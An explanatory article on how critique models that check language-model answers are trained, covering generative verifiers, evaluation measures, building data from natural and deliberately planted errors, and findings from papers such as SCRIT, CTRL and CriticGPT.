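# Training critique models: how the data is built and how the models are trained

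## What a critique model is and what it must learn

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it and describes what is wrong with the answer. The critique usually ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The answer normally comes from another language model, which researchers call the policy, although a model can also criticise its own work. Some developers show critiques to human graders, who then miss fewer mistakes. Others give the critiques to the policy so that it can try again, or use only the verdicts to discard bad answers.

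One grade-school word problem asks how much Tim saves each month by replacing a 60-dollar cable package with streaming. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The policy model prices the bundle at 80% of 10 dollars, or 8 dollars, adds Netflix and answers that he saves 42 dollars. The critic checks the steps and judges the answer incorrect, because the two bundled services cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it. The correct answer is 34 dollars. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Generative Verifiers* because the wrong answer reads so well. A conventional scoring model rated it 0.999 out of 1.

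Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer, $c$ for the critique and $y'$ for the repaired answer, the one the policy writes after reading the critique. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_\phi$ for the critic, one full round is

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, c).$$

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning: a value network that takes a situation (for a language model, the text so far) and outputs one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. It steadies the training of another model and is not needed once training ends. A critique model, by contrast, writes text for a reader and is the model that training is meant to produce. Both can appear in the same run, since a critique model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, usually has its own value network.

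### From a bare score to a written critique

The usual way to check answers automatically is to train a model that outputs only a score. Developers collect right answers $y^+$ and wrong answers $y^-$, have the model compute a number $r(x,y)$ between 0 and 1, and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log r(x, y^+)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - r(x, y^-)\right)\right],$$

which pushes the score up on right answers and down on wrong ones. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked, but they too end in a single number. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, object that such a number is hard to interpret and wastes the model's ability to use language. There is also not much a policy can do with a score of 0.3.

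A generative verifier judges by writing. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues append a fixed question $I$, asking whether the answer is correct, and fine-tune the model to produce "Yes" after right answers and "No" after wrong ones. The score is the probability of the "Yes" token:

$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

In the fuller version the model first writes out its reasoning, which is to say a critique, and only then answers. Any single critique can contain a mistake of its own, so they sample $K$ of them and average:

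$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_i, I), \qquad c_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y).$$

The full formula also conditions on a short prompt for step-by-step checking. They used $K = 32$. The average was 0.0015 on Tim's cable bill. It was 0.438 on a harder problem, where the policy had made a mistake simplifying the equation of a line, so the verifier was only narrowly correct.

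"Generative Verifiers" tested the method mainly by Best-of-N, in which the policy writes N answers and the verifier picks one. A small verifier choosing among answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised the share of competition problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. The models are old now, and the exact figures matter less than the comparison between verifiers. The one-token version did about as well as the conventional scorer, or slightly better, and most of the gain came when the verifier wrote its reasoning first.

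Most current work on verifiers that reason in text comes from that design, and later papers have changed nearly every part of it. Yu and colleagues put a continuous score after the critique and trained on critiques that the model had written and filtered itself. Zhang and colleagues had named reinforcement learning as a next step. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to programming problems, using an algorithm called GRPO and rewarding critiques that led to working code. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a verifier to imitate what it would write if it could see a reference solution. Training models to check their own answers also seems to make them better at producing answers, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*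 (2026) reports.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for critique models. It already used one piece of the formula, scoring answers by the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The OpenAI team fine-tuned language models on human demonstrations of several linked tasks: summarising one aspect of a text, saying whether a summary has a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether a critique is valid, and rewriting the summary. In one example, the question is about a story's setting, the summary places it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

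Human labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of that increase could have come from labelers accepting bogus critiques, so the team also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Labelers caught the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong, and knowing why

Saunders and colleagues had a model choose the better of two answers either by its "Yes" probability or by how serious a flaw its critique had found, with a human or a checking program confirming the flaw. On summaries and logic puzzles, choosing by probability worked better, so the models could apparently detect a bad answer without being able to describe what was wrong with it. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by critique worked better. Across model sizes, the researchers saw no clear trend towards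 the gap between the two methods closing.

A critic therefore has two things to learn. The first is verdict accuracy, which papers often call discrimination or discriminability, and which means judging correctly whether $y$ is right. The second is helpfulness, which means writing a $c$ that lets the policy fix a wrong answer without spoiling a right one. A critic can be good at one and bad at the other, even though finding the flaw should settle the verdict. It can base a correct verdict on clues unrelated to the flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a careless labeler. A critic can also give excellent advice about wrong answers and still lead the policy to abandon right ones.

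The standard measures are these:

- **Verdict accuracy** is the share of answers on which the verdict matches the truth.
- **Share of wrong answers repaired**, $\rho$, is the probability that $y'$ is right given that $y$ was wrong.
- **Share of right answers spoiled**, $\sigma$, is the probability that $y'$ is wrong given that $y$ was right.
- **Precision of reported problems** is the share of the problems in a critique that really exist.
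- **Recall of reported problems** is the share of the real problems in an answer that the critique mentions.

If the policy starts with accuracy $a$, its accuracy after one round of repair is

$$a + (1 - a)\rho - a\sigma.$$

A strong policy has a large $a$, so even a small spoiling rate can cancel the critic's gains from repairs. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a critic that repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones lowers accuracy to 89.3%.

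Papers use different denominators for these rates, which causes confusion. Xie and colleagues describe their two rates as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right answers, but the figures in their tables add up only as shares of all problems. The policy solves 7.88% of problems, an untrained critic's repairs add 2.30 points, and spoiled answers subtract 1.82, for a result of 8.36%. Dividing by the number of initially wrong or initially right answers shows more clearly what training did to their critic. The verdict column is an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, averaged over working and failing programs.

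| Critic | Verdict F1 | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Solved after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.5% | 23% | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned on written critiques | 68.6 | 3.8% | 38% | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 5.1% | 11% | 11.76% |

Fine-tuning made the critic's verdicts much more accurate but didn't improve the final result, because its critiques led the policy to change more correct answers to wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then barely changed the verdicts but greatly improved the repairs of wrong answers. These results clearly separate the ability to judge answers from the ability to help correct them. However, the benchmark is difficult, and the policy initially solved so few problems that the rate at which correct answers were spoiled is based on a small sample.

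Other experiments find the same split. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three rewards that depended only on whether the policy's answers were correct. Each reward made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers, but worse at judging the other kind. Some of the resulting critics were too cautious and left errors in place, while others interfered with good answers. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which applies critics to building web pages, training on both verdicts and helpfulness worked better than training on either alone.

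A critique's text helps the policy even when the verdict is always correct. Wu and Raghunathan tested this by giving the policy true verdicts. Compared with telling the policy only that its solution appeared to be wrong, adding an untrained model's comments raised the share of hard maths problems solved by 5.2 percentage points, and a trained critic's comments added another 3.2. The abilities to judge and to advise do overlap somewhat, though. When Xi and colleagues also supplied true verdicts, the critic they had trained on both judging and repairs led to better repairs than critics trained on repairs alone, which suggests that learning to judge had also improved its advice.

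Verdict accuracy can mislead when quoted alone, so it is safer to look at verdicts on right and wrong answers separately. A critic that approves everything scores 90% on a policy that is right 90% of the time, but it never catches an error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares verifiers by how much more often the answers they accept are right than answers overall. By that measure, models that judged their own answers more accurately were often no better at filtering them.

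The precision and recall of reported problems trade off against each other. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on OpenAI's code-reviewing critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and more reports of bugs that don't exist. Recall is also hard to measure, because someone has to know what the real problems are.

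### Why the data comes first

The main obstacle to training a critic is that it learns to find flaws from flawed answers, and a good policy produces few of them. McAleese and colleagues give this as a reason against training only on unmodified answers, since many contain no severe issue and teach the critic little. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers could find nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, against less than 15% for the weakest. As the policy improves, useful examples become rarer and the remaining flaws become harder to see. Some of the summaries that drew no criticism probably had flaws too. Labelers found a flaw in 54% of model-written summaries when unaided and in 78% with a critic's help.

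A language model that has not been trained to find faults tends to approve what it reads. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such results, cites a verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

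Models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues found that the better a model is at solving problems, the more readily it accepts wrong answers from itself or its own model family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on medical questions about images, using more than 122,000 judgments in which six models assessed their own and one another's wrong answers. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how easy each model's errors were to miss.

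This tendency has exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a maths reward model that accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, some of them very recent, to write programs that check the work of AI agents, and all of them were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting bad work. Writing a checking program is a different job from reading an answer and commenting on it, so this doesn't overturn the other findings. But a developer should measure which way a particular critic leans before trying to correct it.

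With an answer key, the developer can determine that $y$ is wrong, and so what the verdict should be, but as Wu and Raghunathan point out, the key doesn't teach the critic where the flaw is. For example, a plausible proof might fail because of one missed boundary case, which the key wouldn't identify. The critic's training data also needs a sensible mix of right and wrong answers, or the model can do well by always giving the more common verdict. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

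Training a critic starts with collecting wrong answers, either the policy's own or answers with errors planted in them, and accurate descriptions of what is wrong in them. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the critic to write critiques in the right form. Reinforcement learning trains it further, with a reward that comes either from a model of human preferences or from results that a program can check. The developer then has to test whether the critic catches errors it has never seen, and how often it reports errors that don't exist.

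## Collecting a model's own wrong answers and writing critiques of them

The most direct source of flawed answers is the policy itself. A mistake that it makes while trying to answer correctly is a natural error, as opposed to one that somebody puts into an answer on purpose. Natural errors are the kind a critic will meet in use, and producing them costs only computing time. Getting a true description of each one is much harder, because a model without special training tends to approve what it reads. The usual solution is to show the model that writes the critiques something the finished critic won't have, such as a correct solution or the result of running the code, and to delete it from the record afterwards. The whole procedure has six steps:

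1. Sample several answers to each question.
2. Sort them into right and wrong, using a reference answer or, for code, unit tests (small checks that a program gives the expected output).
3. Keep the questions that have at least one answer of each kind.
4. Have a model write a critique of each answer with the extra help in view.
5. Check the critique, usually by asking whether the correction it proposes holds up.
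6. Remove the help, so that the training example contains only the question, the answer and the critique.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, carried out all six steps for mathematics. Their method, SCRIT, used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write and check all the critiques, then trained the same model on them.

### Sampling and sorting the answers

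SCRIT started from 452,000 maths problems, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Seven other models each wrote one solution to every problem. Some were small maths models with 1.5 billion parameters, and others were large general models.

Requiring both a right and a wrong answer removes more questions than one might expect. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$ and the developer draws $n$ independent answers, the chance of getting both kinds is

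$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With seven answers, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 52% for a question the policy solves nine times in ten, but only 7% for one it solves 99 times in a hundred. Drawing 32 answers raises the 7% to about 28%. Questions the policy never solves also drop out, because they have no correct solution to compare with, even though a critic would be most useful on them. Mixing models of different strengths helps, since a weak model often fails where a strong one succeeds, but many of the errors then aren't the policy's own. Tang and colleagues also capped each model's contribution at 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong solutions. They were left with 665,000 problem-solution pairs, half with correct solutions.

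If a right answer is sorted as wrong, the model has to write a critique of a flaw that doesn't exist. A program that compares answers character by character can make this mistake, because it treats $-\sqrt{2}+1$ and $1-\sqrt{2}$ as different, an example from *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers had a second model judge whether two answers were equivalent and confirmed its decisions by hand. Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct do the sorting.

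Errors in the answer key matter because it is used to decide which of the model's answers are wrong, and two checks found error rates of around 15%. Tang and colleagues didn't trust the solutions that came with their problems, so they had a specialist maths model write new ones and kept those that a reward model scored highly. When people checked 100 of the resulting answers, about 85 were right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

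Unit tests need cleaning too. Xie and colleagues cut the dataset for their code critic from 26,443 competitive programming problems to 18,820 by removing malformed problems and tests, duplicates, and 47 problems that also appeared in their benchmarks.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even with a perfect answer key, checking final answers catches only the errors that change them. In one example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems, a model calculates 26,047 where the correct value is 25,913. The next step takes the smaller of two numbers, $\min(88 \times 26047 - 96,\ -69)$, which is −69 with either value, so the final answer is still correct.

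Models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning more often on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. Much stronger models still make such errors. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 24 of the 154 with a right answer (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *ProcessBench*, whose experts counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a step as false merely because its justification was incomplete.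 *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) examined flawed solutions to olympiad problems and found that most of the errors were logical fallacies and guesses.

Solutions that reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning are all labeled "right". The training data then includes critiques that approve bad arguments. On olympiad problems, flawed solutions could make up a third or a half of the examples labeled right. A critic trained on this data learns to overlook any error that leaves the final answer correct.

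Step-level labels address this by recording the first wrong step, if there is one, regardless of the final answer. Annotators usually stop at that step because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution gets $x = 2$ where it should have $x = 3$, the algebra that follows may be valid but still give wrong results.

The labels take a lot of work to produce. For ProcessBench, three people with doctoral-level mathematics read each solution, and the team brought in a fourth and fifth when they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the data because no three of the five agreed. The experts hesitated so much over unfamiliar problems that the team gave them the reference solutions. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

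A critic can also find the wrong step without understanding the mistake. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a problem about handshakes, the critic picks the same step as the human annotator but misreads what is wrong with it and changes the answer to 22. The correct answer is 12. So a critique has to explain the mistake correctly as well as locate it, and hardly anyone can pay experts to write hundreds of thousands of such critiques.

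### Writing the critique with a correct solution in view

When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read solutions without help, it often approved wrong steps and then gave misleading advice. Tang and colleagues call this rubber-stamping. To counter it, they use "contrastive critique", in which the model sees a correct reference solution to the same problem while it criticises the given one. Valid solutions to a problem usually rely on the same mathematical ideas, so the reference helps even when its steps don't match those of the solution being criticised.

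The reference comes from the same pool of sampled solutions. For each wrong solution, the program picks a correct one at random. For each correct solution, it picks a different correct one, so that the model is also trained to approve sound work that doesn't look like the reference. A solution counts as correct whenever its final answer matches the key, so some of the references must contain bad reasoning.

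The prompt divides the work into four stages. First, the model looks only at the reference solution and writes down its key concepts, critical steps and likely pitfalls. Then it goes through the other solution step by step, and at the first error it names the type of mistake, suggests a correction and stops checking. Third, it gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step. Finally, it writes a corrected solution that follows the original approach up to the error and continues correctly from there.

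The check looks only at this corrected solution, $t$. The same model reads it without any reference and gives a verdict $g(x, t)$ made up of two numbers. The first is 1 if the solution is correct, and the second is the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The critique $c$ passes if

$$g(x, t) = (1, -1).$$

This check is weaker than it looks because it doesn't compare the corrected answer with the known one. The judge is also the same model that approved bad solutions too readily without a reference, and here it again works without one. If a critique wrongly approves a bad solution, the "correction" repeats that solution, and only the judge's second reading can catch the mistake. The check does seem to catch contradictions well. In one trigonometry problem, the model missed the first error, at step 12, even with the reference. Its correction ended in an answer that conflicted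 with the rest of the working, and the check rejected the critique.

Of the 665,000 pairs, 342,000 (51.4%) passed. The pass rate was 91.8% on GSM8K, 64.6% on MATH, 27.1% on olympiad problems and 22.1% on problems from a competition forum. The rate also fell from 91.7% to 15.5% as the number of different answers among the seven models rose from one to seven. Problems with only one answer shouldn't have both right and wrong solutions, so some of those pairs may be sorting mistakes or solutions that never reached an answer. The surviving data therefore leans heavily towards easy problems. Pass rates varied little with the model that wrote the solution, from 48.9% to 57.4%.

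Tang and colleagues then balanced the right and wrong solutions one to one and trained on 170,000 examples. Each input is the problem and the solution under review, and the target is the step-by-step critique, the conclusion and the correction. They removed the reference solution and the first-stage analysis of it, so the trained critic has to assess solutions without the reference that was used to write the critiques.

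### A stricter check

A stricter check compares the corrected answer with the answer key. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fixed rule for each case, and its critiques go through solutions step by step. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the critiques at first. Later, the trained critic critiqued its own solutions, with GPT-4 Turbo as a fallback.

| Original answer | Critique | Repaired answer | What happens |
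|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Finds no error | – | Sample another critique |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Wrong | Sample another critique and repair |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Right | Keep the critique and the repair |
| Right | Finds no error | – | Keep the critique |
| Right | Finds an error | – | Sample another critique |

The rule in the second row discards some good critiques, because a repair can fail even when the critique was correct. This skews the data towards mistakes that are easy to fix. The rule in the last row again has trouble with right answers, because it discards a critique that catches a real error in a right-answer solution and makes the model try again until it approves the solution. SCRIT's looser rule keeps such a critique if its correction is sound.

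The team also checked a sample of the finished data by hand. They counted a critique of a wrong solution as valid only if it found the first wrong step and gave the right reason. By that standard, 86% were valid on GSM8K and 85% on MATH. Of the critiques that approved a right answer, all were valid on GSM8K and 92% on MATH, and the other 8% approved a solution that contained a mistake. These are good results for data that took no expert time, but about one in seven critiques of wrong answers still picked the wrong step or gave the wrong reason, on problems that are now easy for leading models.

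### Which choices made a difference

Tang and colleagues tested their choices with two measures. One is how often the critic's correction reaches the right answer, averaged over three test sets. The other is an F1 score for finding the first error, balanced between right and wrong solutions. The critic gets credit only if it comes within one step of the human label and produces a valid correction.

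The reference solution mattered most. Before training, the model scored 53.0 on corrections and 37.8 on finding errors. Training on critiques it had written without a reference raised these scores to about 55.1 and 38.7, and more data didn't help. Training on contrastive critiques of the same solutions, written with a reference, raised them to 58.3 and 45.1. A third version, trained on errors the model had inserted itself, did worse than both. The critiques written without a reference taught the model almost nothing about locating mistakes, which makes sense if many of them approved solutions without properly checking them.

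They tested the other choices with 10,000 training examples each:

| Training data | Corrections | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| Without the check | 56.0 | 37.2 |
| Three right solutions to each wrong one | 55.1 | 38.1 |
| Three wrong solutions to each right one | 56.6 | 41.0 |
| Solutions from a single model (range over seven) | 55.9–56.5 | 39.2–40.9 |
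| Problems with the most disagreement first | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Problems with the least disagreement first | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Only GSM8K and MATH problems | 55.4 | 38.8 |

Each setting has only one figure, so differences of less than a point may well be due to chance. The 3-point drop in error detection when the check is removed is probably not due to chance, and it suggests that even a weak filter is worth having.

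Too many right solutions hurt performance on both measures, while too many wrong ones did no clear harm. I would not rely on the second result if the goal were to avoid rejecting right answers, because one of the three test sets contains only wrong solutions, so the average favors a critic that is quick to judge solutions wrong.

The source of the solutions made little difference. Errors from a model with 1.5 billion parameters were about as useful as errors from models many times its size. But none of the seven models was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the critic's own model, so the comparison doesn't show what a critic gains from seeing its own model's mistakes. SCRIT's full training raised correction accuracy on that model's own solutions only from 61.7% to 62.9%, compared with a rise from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately incorrect ones. The model's own solutions may have contained fewer errors to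 fix. The evidence in *Critic-CoT* is mixed. Data from the critic's own solutions gave more accurate verdicts than the earlier data on competition problems (71.8% against 69.0%) but less accurate ones on grade-school problems (85.5% against 89.3%). Combining the two datasets gave the most accurate verdicts on both kinds of problem.

The most surprising result in the table is that training on easier problems, where the seven models mostly agreed, made the critic better at finding errors, while training on the most contested problems made it worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model writes more reliable critiques of simpler problems. The pass rates fit that explanation. Where only a quarter of critiques pass a lenient check, quite a few of those that pass are probably bad too. A developer who wants hard examples may need a stronger model to write the critiques, or a better check.

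More data improved both correction and error finding. The first 10,000 examples brought 3.8 of the 5.3 points gained on corrections, but only 2.4 of the 7.3 points gained on finding errors. Using the trained critic to write two more rounds of critiques raised the two scores to 59.1 and 47.5. The subject of the training data also mattered. A critic trained on just 10,000 critiques of science problems reached 67.4% on a balanced set of science solutions, while the one trained on the full maths data reached 61.4%.

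### Critiques of code, written from test results

For programs, tests can replace the reference solution. In CTRL (Xie et al.), a sandbox runs the policy's program, and the outcome determines the hint given to the model that writes the critique.

| Outcome | Hint |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | The program is correct, and brief praise will do |
| Fails every test | The program is entirely wrong, and the critique should advise a fresh start |
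| Passes some tests | The input, the expected output and the actual output |
| Crashes | The code at fault and the error it raised |

An initial experiment showed that the hints, which were test results, helped most when the model reasoned about them in a critique before revising its program. Critiques written without test results had barely helped, and the model solved 8.36% of a set of hard programming problems with them. Given only the raw test results, it solved 8.97%. When it used the test results to write a critique and then revised its program, it solved 11.76% and broke no working programs.

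Xie and colleagues prompted the model not to mention the hint or give a solution, and they filtered out critiques that mentioned the hint anyway. For fine-tuning, they took one program and one critique per problem and left the hint out of the input. This technique, called context distillation, teaches a model to respond as if it still had information that was removed from its input.

A critique can still contain information from the hint after every mention of the hint is removed. For example, it may state that a program prints 7 for a certain input, which the writer knew from the sandbox. The trained critic would have to trace the program to work out that output, and if it can't, the training example encourages it to make up a plausible number. SCRIT's data carries the same risk wherever a critique depends on something the writer could only have got from the reference.

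The hints also give the critic little practice at diagnosing the most broken programs. If a program fails only some tests, the hint includes a specific test case for the critic to explain, but if it fails all of them, the hint is to start again. At this stage, Xie and colleagues didn't require a critique to lead to a working program. They made that the reward later, in reinforcement learning.

### Approving every step, and rejecting only the answer

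Giving the model that writes the critiques a reference solution makes it less likely to approve wrong answers without checking them, but causes another problem. Tang and colleagues found critiques in which the model approved every intermediate step, then called the last one wrong because the answer differed from the reference. The verdict is correct, so a filter that checks only verdicts would keep such a critique even though it doesn't identify the real mistake. The trained critic can't use this method either, because it won't have a reference to compare with. Checking the corrected solution catches some of these cases, because a solution that keeps the faulty steps and changes only the ending tends to contradict itself.

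The experiments by Yeadon and colleagues show how strongly models rely on a reference answer. Eight models looked for errors in the 237 physics solutions. When they were given the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For solutions with a right answer but a hidden error, the share flagged fell by 8 points, though the margin of error includes zero. The models had been explicitly warned that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

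Then the team gave seven of the models false references. When the prompt presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no reference. The team also took 50 sound solutions and presented a wrong answer as the correct one, which raised the share flagged by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a correct step in the middle of the working.

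That last figure is the most worrying for anyone building training data. A critique that rejects only the final line is easy to spot, but one that faults correct steps in detail looks like careful work. If 15% of an answer key is wrong, a model that sees the key may write many such critiques, all of them confident. Yeadon and colleagues gave the model only a final answer. SCRIT's critiques may suffer less from this problem because a full worked solution gives a model more to reason with, but the experiment didn't test that.

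One way to limit the damage is to give help only where the model needs it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. They ran the code to assign each proposal one of five labels, from a big win to a loss. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote eight critiques of each proposal without knowing the result, and the team kept one with the correct prediction. If all eight were wrong, they told the model that its most common guess was incorrect and had it write eight more. Only if those also failed did they reveal the answer and ask for reasoning to match. The three stages produced 44.4%, 31.6% and 23.9% of the examples.

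For the first group, at least, the model had no known answer to argue towards, but it may still have reached the right verdict by luck. Random guessing among five labels would hit the right one at least once in eight tries 83% of the time, and random guessing between correct and incorrect would do so over 99% of the time. A right verdict is therefore weak evidence that a critique's reasoning is sound, so the method also needs to check the correction or the location of the error.

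A developer can check for both failures before training anything. To measure rubber-stamping, the developer can count how often the critiques approve answers known to be wrong. If many critiques place the error in the last step, that suggests the model is comparing answers instead of reading the working, since a large share of first errors in the ProcessBench solutions came early, within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH. To find invented errors, the developer can repeat the false-reference test on a few dozen sound solutions and count how many the model now says contain an error.

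## Planting errors on purpose, and how they compare with natural ones

Planting an error avoids the hard part of using a natural one, which is finding out what went wrong. A person or a program changes something in a working answer and records the change, so the error is already identified and the original answer serves as the correction. Planting also provides errors on questions that the policy almost always answers correctly, where natural ones could take a long time to collect. However, planted errors may differ from the ones policies really make, which would teach the critic to find the wrong things.

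Suppose the question asks for a Python function that merges overlapping intervals, and the policy gives this correct answer:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The altered version differs only in the fifth line:

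```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The rest of the record is short:

- **Description of the bug:** If one interval lies inside the previous one, this line shortens the merged interval. For [1, 10] and [2, 3], the function returns [1, 3] when it should return [1, 10].
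- **Correction:** Keep the larger of the two endpoints, `max(merged[-1][1], end)`.

The bug is easy to miss because the altered function still merges [1, 4] and [3, 6] correctly. The record also gives two training examples, one pairing the altered version with the description and a verdict of incorrect, and the other pairing the original with a verdict of correct. Both have the same question and nearly the same code, so the critic can't get the verdicts right by judging how hard the question is or how tidy the code looks.

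The planter has to check that the change introduces an error. Replacing `<=` with `<` in the fourth line would keep [1, 2] and [2, 3] apart, but the question doesn't say whether intervals that only touch should count as overlapping. The original code also has to be correct. If it already has a bug, the description of the planted error won't cover it, and a critic that reports it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

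### How OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

For CriticGPT, OpenAI paid people to plant the bugs. McAleese and colleagues call this tampering, and it produced the large majority of their training data. The contractors came from the pool that helped train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each of them worked through these steps:

1. Take a question and the code that ChatGPT wrote in answer to it, and edit the code to introduce subtle bugs.
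2. After each bug, write an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. Run a current critic on the altered code and check that it misses the bug in at least one of three samples.
4. Rank four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own explanations, and rate whether each critique mentions each planted bug.

The contractors tended to rate their own critique more highly than independent raters did, although they sometimes preferred a model's.

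The check in the third step is fairly lenient. If the critic catches a bug with probability $q$ on each try, the chance that it misses at least once in three tries is

$$1 - q^3.$$

A bug the critic catches half the time passes the rule 87.5% of the time, and one it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The rule therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic finds nearly every time. OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to find. The remaining bugs are probably also useful for the ranking step, because comparing two critiques is most informative when only one mentions the bug. The team updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors planted many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

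One reason for tampering was that unmodified answers often contain no serious flaw. Another was that a planted bug gives the contractors who rank critiques something definite to look for. When they don't know what is wrong with the code, their preferences depend partly on style. They may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice an important problem that every critique has missed. The contractors agreed with one another more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, but agreed significantly more often when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it.

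The team planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers instead of using an existing collection of bugs, so the rest of the code stayed close to what the critic would be given in use.

Planting a bug can leave traces in the code, such as a comment that no longer matches the line below it, and a critic could learn to detect those traces instead of the bug. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers, called discriminators, to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and performance improved smoothly with size, so the edits left no obvious traces. The test can't rule out fainter ones, because larger models might do better either by detecting them or by understanding the bugs. But the critics didn't depend only on the same clues as the discriminators. Among the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted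 bug about 54% of the time.

### Planting by rule and by prompt

Contractors are expensive, and a simple program can plant errors for almost nothing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained a critic to find cases where a model cites the wrong value from a table or leaves out a row it needed. For one version of the critic, they planted errors with four rules:

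- Swap a value that the answer uses with another from the same column.
- Swap it with another value from the same row.
- Delete the row that contains the value from the table.
- If the answer lists every row of the table, delete one from the list and renumber the rest.

The model Qwen3-8B then continued from the altered material three times, and only the cases where the final answer changed were kept. This check makes it likely that the planted error affects the answer, but it also excludes harmless errors, which are common in practice. When Qwen3-8B misread a table in WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, it still reached the correct answer 47% of the time.

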